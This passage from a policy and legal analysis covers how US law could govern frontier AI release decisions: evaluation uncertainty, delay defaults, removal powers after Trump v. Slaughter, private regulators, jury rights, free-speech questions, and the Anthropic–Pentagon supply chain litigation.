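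More time might not have produced a clear answer. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If a law had set the limit at a doubling, METR could not have told officials with any confidence whether Anthropic had exceeded it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that evaluators lack agreed methods for measuring loss of control and AI-driven self-improvement, and even for measuring cyber and weapons capabilities.

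For now, METR and CAISI could each give a useful answer to a narrow question, but only an informed opinion on whether a model is safe. Moving the work from one to the other would not solve this problem.

### When time runs out

Some evaluations will be late, so a statute has to specify whether the developer may release the model anyway, as in OpenAI's plan, or must wait, as under a strict approval rule.

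Waiting *t* more weeks is worthwhile if

*d* × *p* × *H* > *w* × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the release would cause a catastrophe, *H* the harm, *d* the chance that the finished evaluation would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, and *w* the benefit lost in each week of delay. Suppose *p* is 0.1 per cent, *H* is $1 trillion and *w* is $100 million. If *d* is 50 per cent, a delay of up to five weeks is worth the cost. If *d* is only 10 per cent, the limit is one week. Poor tests therefore weaken the case for delay, because there is little point in waiting for an evaluation that would probably miss the danger.

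These numbers are invented, but the formula also suggests that using one default for every model would be a mistake. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can release the model when the deadline passes and still withdraw it if the evaluation ends badly. Withdrawal would prevent some of the harm, so there is less to gain by waiting. Once a company posts the weights, it can't withdraw them, so it can't prevent any of *H* that way. A reasonable rule would release hosted models by default, perhaps to vetted customers first, and hold back downloadable weights until the evaluation was complete. Sexton's proposal for tiered release, which would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, would fit the part of the rule for hosted models.

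Either default also gives someone a reason to delay. If the model can be released once the review deadline passes, a developer gains by handing over records late, so the clock should stop until the evaluator has them. If the model is held back, officials can stall, and a private evaluator with a long queue could demand a higher fee. Allowing a single short extension, with published reasons, would limit both problems. The agency should also publish the dates on which each clock started and stopped. Otherwise, an official could help a favoured company by declaring its file complete a month before a rival's.

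## What the courts allow and what they protect

The president could dismiss an agency head who refused to do such favours, and since June 2026 Congress has had little power to prevent it.

### Dismissal by the president

For 90 years, the usual way to protect an American regulator from political pressure was to set up an independent commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). On 29 June 2026 it overruled that case by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

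The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers it executive power to write binding rules for private parties, decide cases against them or sue them in the government's name. An AI commission that could block releases would do at least one of these. The ruling covers only the FTC, but courts would probably strike down removal protection for an AI commission too. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could hardly claim.

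A commission has therefore lost its main legal advantage over an ordinary department such as Commerce. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be one. Even without that power, the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce and appoint a successor who is more willing to replace the Under Secretary. The ruling may also weaken job protection for civil servants, including government scientists who might have to refuse to exaggerate a test result.

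Congress can still control how an agency decides. It could require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose a five-seat commission needs four votes to block a model, and the president's party holds three seats. The president's allies could not block a critic's model without persuading a member from outside the party. The law would have to require four votes, not four-fifths of the members in office, or the president could dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty. But the rule wouldn't prevent favours, because a friend's model can be released without a vote. Any two members could also stop the commission from blocking a dangerous model.

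Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, instead seeks independence outside government by proposing a single private regulator. Like the one the White House considered in July, it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Its board members would serve terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A government supervisor would approve the regulator's rules and hear appeals, but the president could dismiss the supervisor's head. *Slaughter* therefore strengthens the case for private testers, but mainly as a way to protect their findings, since private testing doesn't protect the final decision.

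### Public power in private hands

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the district. The Court objected that companies would be regulating their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers' boards only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

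In its most recent ruling on the question, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed private advisers a large role. It upheld a telephone subsidy fund for which a private company calculates the figures and a federal agency sets the charge. The challengers said the agency rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough "regardless of how freely given", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains.

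Courts are therefore unlikely to object to evaluators who only advise an official. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement would probably satisfy them even if the Secretary always followed the evaluator's advice.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether private bodies may enforce rules themselves. A federal law lets a private horse-racing authority investigate, fine and sue people in the sport. The Fifth Circuit found this unconstitutional because the authority doesn't need permission from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act, and its penalties normally take effect before the FTC reviews them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because the FTC can review penalties afterwards and could write rules to restrain the authority. As of September 2026, requests for the Supreme Court to settle the matter were pending.

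In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, moved partway towards the stricter view. It concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would in effect have put the firm out of business.

| What the private body does | Closest case | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to an official, who decides | *Consumers' Research* | Low |
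| Drafts rules that need an agency's approval | *Sunshine Anthracite* | Low |
| Fines and sues, with agency review afterwards | The horse-racing cases | Unsettled |
| Shuts a company out of the market before agency review | *Alpine* | High |
| Sets binding rules for its members' competitors | *Carter Coal* | Unlawful |

A law that kept a model off the market until a private evaluator certified it would fall near the fourth row, unless an official could quickly overrule a refusal. A voluntary scheme is legally safer because a company that dislikes the evaluator can leave. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* calls the point at which Congress makes membership compulsory "the constitutional hinge".

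Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how stockbrokers' self-regulation became steadily more governmental, especially after Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Each added official approval or appeal made the private regulator more accountable but less nimble. Frazier would leave testing and standards to several specialised private bodies and keep fines and suspensions with federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act makes much the same split, though under one department.

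A court could also treat a private regulator as part of the government. The Supreme Court did this with Amtrak, the passenger railway, because Congress had created it, set its goals and kept control of its board. If a court treated Thomas's regulator the same way, it might apply the constitutional rules on appointing and dismissing officials, and the board would lose the independence he wants for it. The supervisor in his proposal could veto board members but not choose them, which makes this less likely. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) already argues that FINRA exercises real executive power without properly appointed officers. Evaluators that exist independently of the statute, have other clients and decide nothing for the government are much less vulnerable to this argument.

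### Fines and juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the fines an agency can impose by itself. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and fined him $300,000. The Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have long decided.

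Agencies can still impose some fines after the ruling, because the Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in older law. A fine for failing to hire an evaluator looks more like a workplace safety fine, while a fine for lying in a risk report looks more like Jarkesy's. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring the agency to sue for penalties, as Anthropic's court-enforcement option would.

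*Jarkesy* gives developers little protection against a block. Judges have traditionally ordered people to stop doing something without a jury, so suspending a model isn't the kind of penalty the Court had in mind. A developer might be entitled to a jury over a $1 million fine but not over a suspension that costs it $100 million in sales. An official with a grudge would therefore find it easier to suspend a model than to fine its developer, even when the suspension does more damage. The ruling hardly affects private evaluators, as long as they don't impose fines.

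### Is a model speech?

In October, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute returned to the free-speech objection in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers constitutionally protected expression. The lawyer Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, makes the underlying claim that a model's output is speech, not conduct. If that is right, an order that stops a release could count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional.

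The government can reply that it is regulating what the model can do. The best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that computer code is a form of speech but upheld a ban on posting the program, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than anything the code expressed to a reader. The court therefore applied a more lenient test than the one for censorship. A rule against releasing models that can break into a hardened network similarly targets what the software can do.

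The argument is harder to make for biological weapons. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm by conveying information, so the government can't easily separate the model's function from its words. The government would probably have to argue that preventing mass death justifies a direct restriction on speech, and that argument is strong if the evidence is good. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to shut down a very popular platform, deferring to the government's judgement about Chinese access to users' data.

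Courts are unlikely to treat everything about a model the same way. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected the views that everything in these systems is speech and that nothing is. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) suggests that rules about the documents in which developers set out a model's values would raise First Amendment problems. A law limited to a few catastrophic capabilities is therefore legally safer than one that lets officials judge whether a model is biased or "woke".

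If a release does count as speech, the procedure for blocking it will matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case there. The FRONTIER Act's bar on early court review would be hard to defend under that rule, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's 72-hour limit comes much closer to meeting it. Private testing wouldn't avoid the problem, because the order to hold back the model would still come from an official.

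### Two rulings on one quarrel

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons has tested whether courts recognize political retaliation. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

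| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the evidence | Slim, and apparently a pretext | "Ample support" |

In California, Judge Rita Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. The company had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

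Officials had supplied most of the evidence themselves. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The whole official rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote it on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the day after the formal designation he emailed the company that they were "very close here" to a deal.

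The government first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter its models during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found unconstitutional retaliation, a denial of due process, and breaches of procurement law, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

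The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority thought that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job and that he had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

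The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Lin thought a supplier that argued openly over contract terms was not an "adversary" plotting sabotage, but the law in the Washington case does not use that word. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in October that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects to how much the ruling lets the government treat as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

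The rest of the difference is probably in how far each court trusted officials. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found almost none. The majority in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon's prediction on that question. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin from a position similar to the majority's, arguing that she gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

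The full D.C. Circuit may change the result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The outcome matters for AI law generally because challenges under the FRONTIER Act would start in the Washington district court, and the D.C. Circuit would hear the appeals.

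A company could still argue that a blocked release differs from the Pentagon case, because the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to the public. But Lin's ruling offers limited reassurance, because she had evidence that a more careful official would not have left. She had insults in public posts, a conclusion announced before the analysis, and a friendly email from the man who had called the company a threat. An official who kept quiet, asked for a technical memo before announcing a conclusion, and cited only test results would leave a judge much less evidence.

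### What a judge can check

A developer that could not prove retaliation would mainly argue that the order was arbitrary. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can set aside a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an explanation too implausible to be a product of expertise. If the Secretary suspended a model that its evaluator had just passed, the judge would ask whether the Secretary had addressed the evaluator's report.

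In court, tests by private evaluators help a developer more than tests by the agency's own staff would. An independent report in the file gives the judge something to compare with the official's reasons. If the agency did all the testing, the file might contain only evidence for one side.

Courts can also reject an official reason that is a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it didn't match the record. But judges normally look only at the agency's own file. Lin considered Michael's email on the question of pretext because the file already showed signs of bad faith, and she said she would have ruled the same way without the email. If the file shows no such signs, a developer might never get to see the internal messages.

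This review is even weaker when national security is involved, because judges are reluctant to second-guess predictions about threats and some of the evidence may be classified. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but still wanted an articulable reason to expect sabotage. She also held that a general appeal to national security did not excuse the Pentagon, as a real emergency could have, from giving Anthropic notice, its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before acting.

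Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act, one of the laws behind the June 2026 directive, from the usual rules on court review, so courts do not apply the ordinary review for arbitrariness. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what the statute allows, but both are harder to prove than that a decision was badly reasoned. The FRONTIER Act's review clause has gaps, but it would give a developer more protection than this.

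Having no statute can sometimes protect a company better than having a weak one. Ball and Frazier found no good candidate for a law that would let the president compel a company to hand over a model for vetting. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise defence contracts and collect information about industry, but neither power fits compulsory model testing. A developer that refused such an order today would have a good case. If Congress authorised compulsory testing, the developer would instead have to challenge how officials had used the power.

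### Winning too late

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, only 17 days after Anthropic sued. By then more than 100 business customers had asked about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

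In Washington, however, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case went on, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). The court did not rule until 25 September, 206 days after the designation, so Anthropic would have spent almost seven months under the label even if it had won.

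A blocked release could follow a similar timeline. Suppose a developer sues on day 45 of an emergency order, when the FRONTIER Act first allows it, and the court takes as long as Lin did. A temporary ruling would arrive on day 62 and a final one on day 216. The first 90-day final order would have lapsed on day 135, and by then the model might be obsolete. The bill's requirement for an early court schedule should speed up the case, but having to read classified test results would limit how quickly a judge could rule.

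A developer that wins its case usually gets no compensation either, because the general law on challenging federal agencies lets a court cancel an unlawful decision but not award damages for it. A larger company can absorb the lost sales, but a start-up with one model and a few months of cash might have to accept whatever conditions officials offered, however strong its case.
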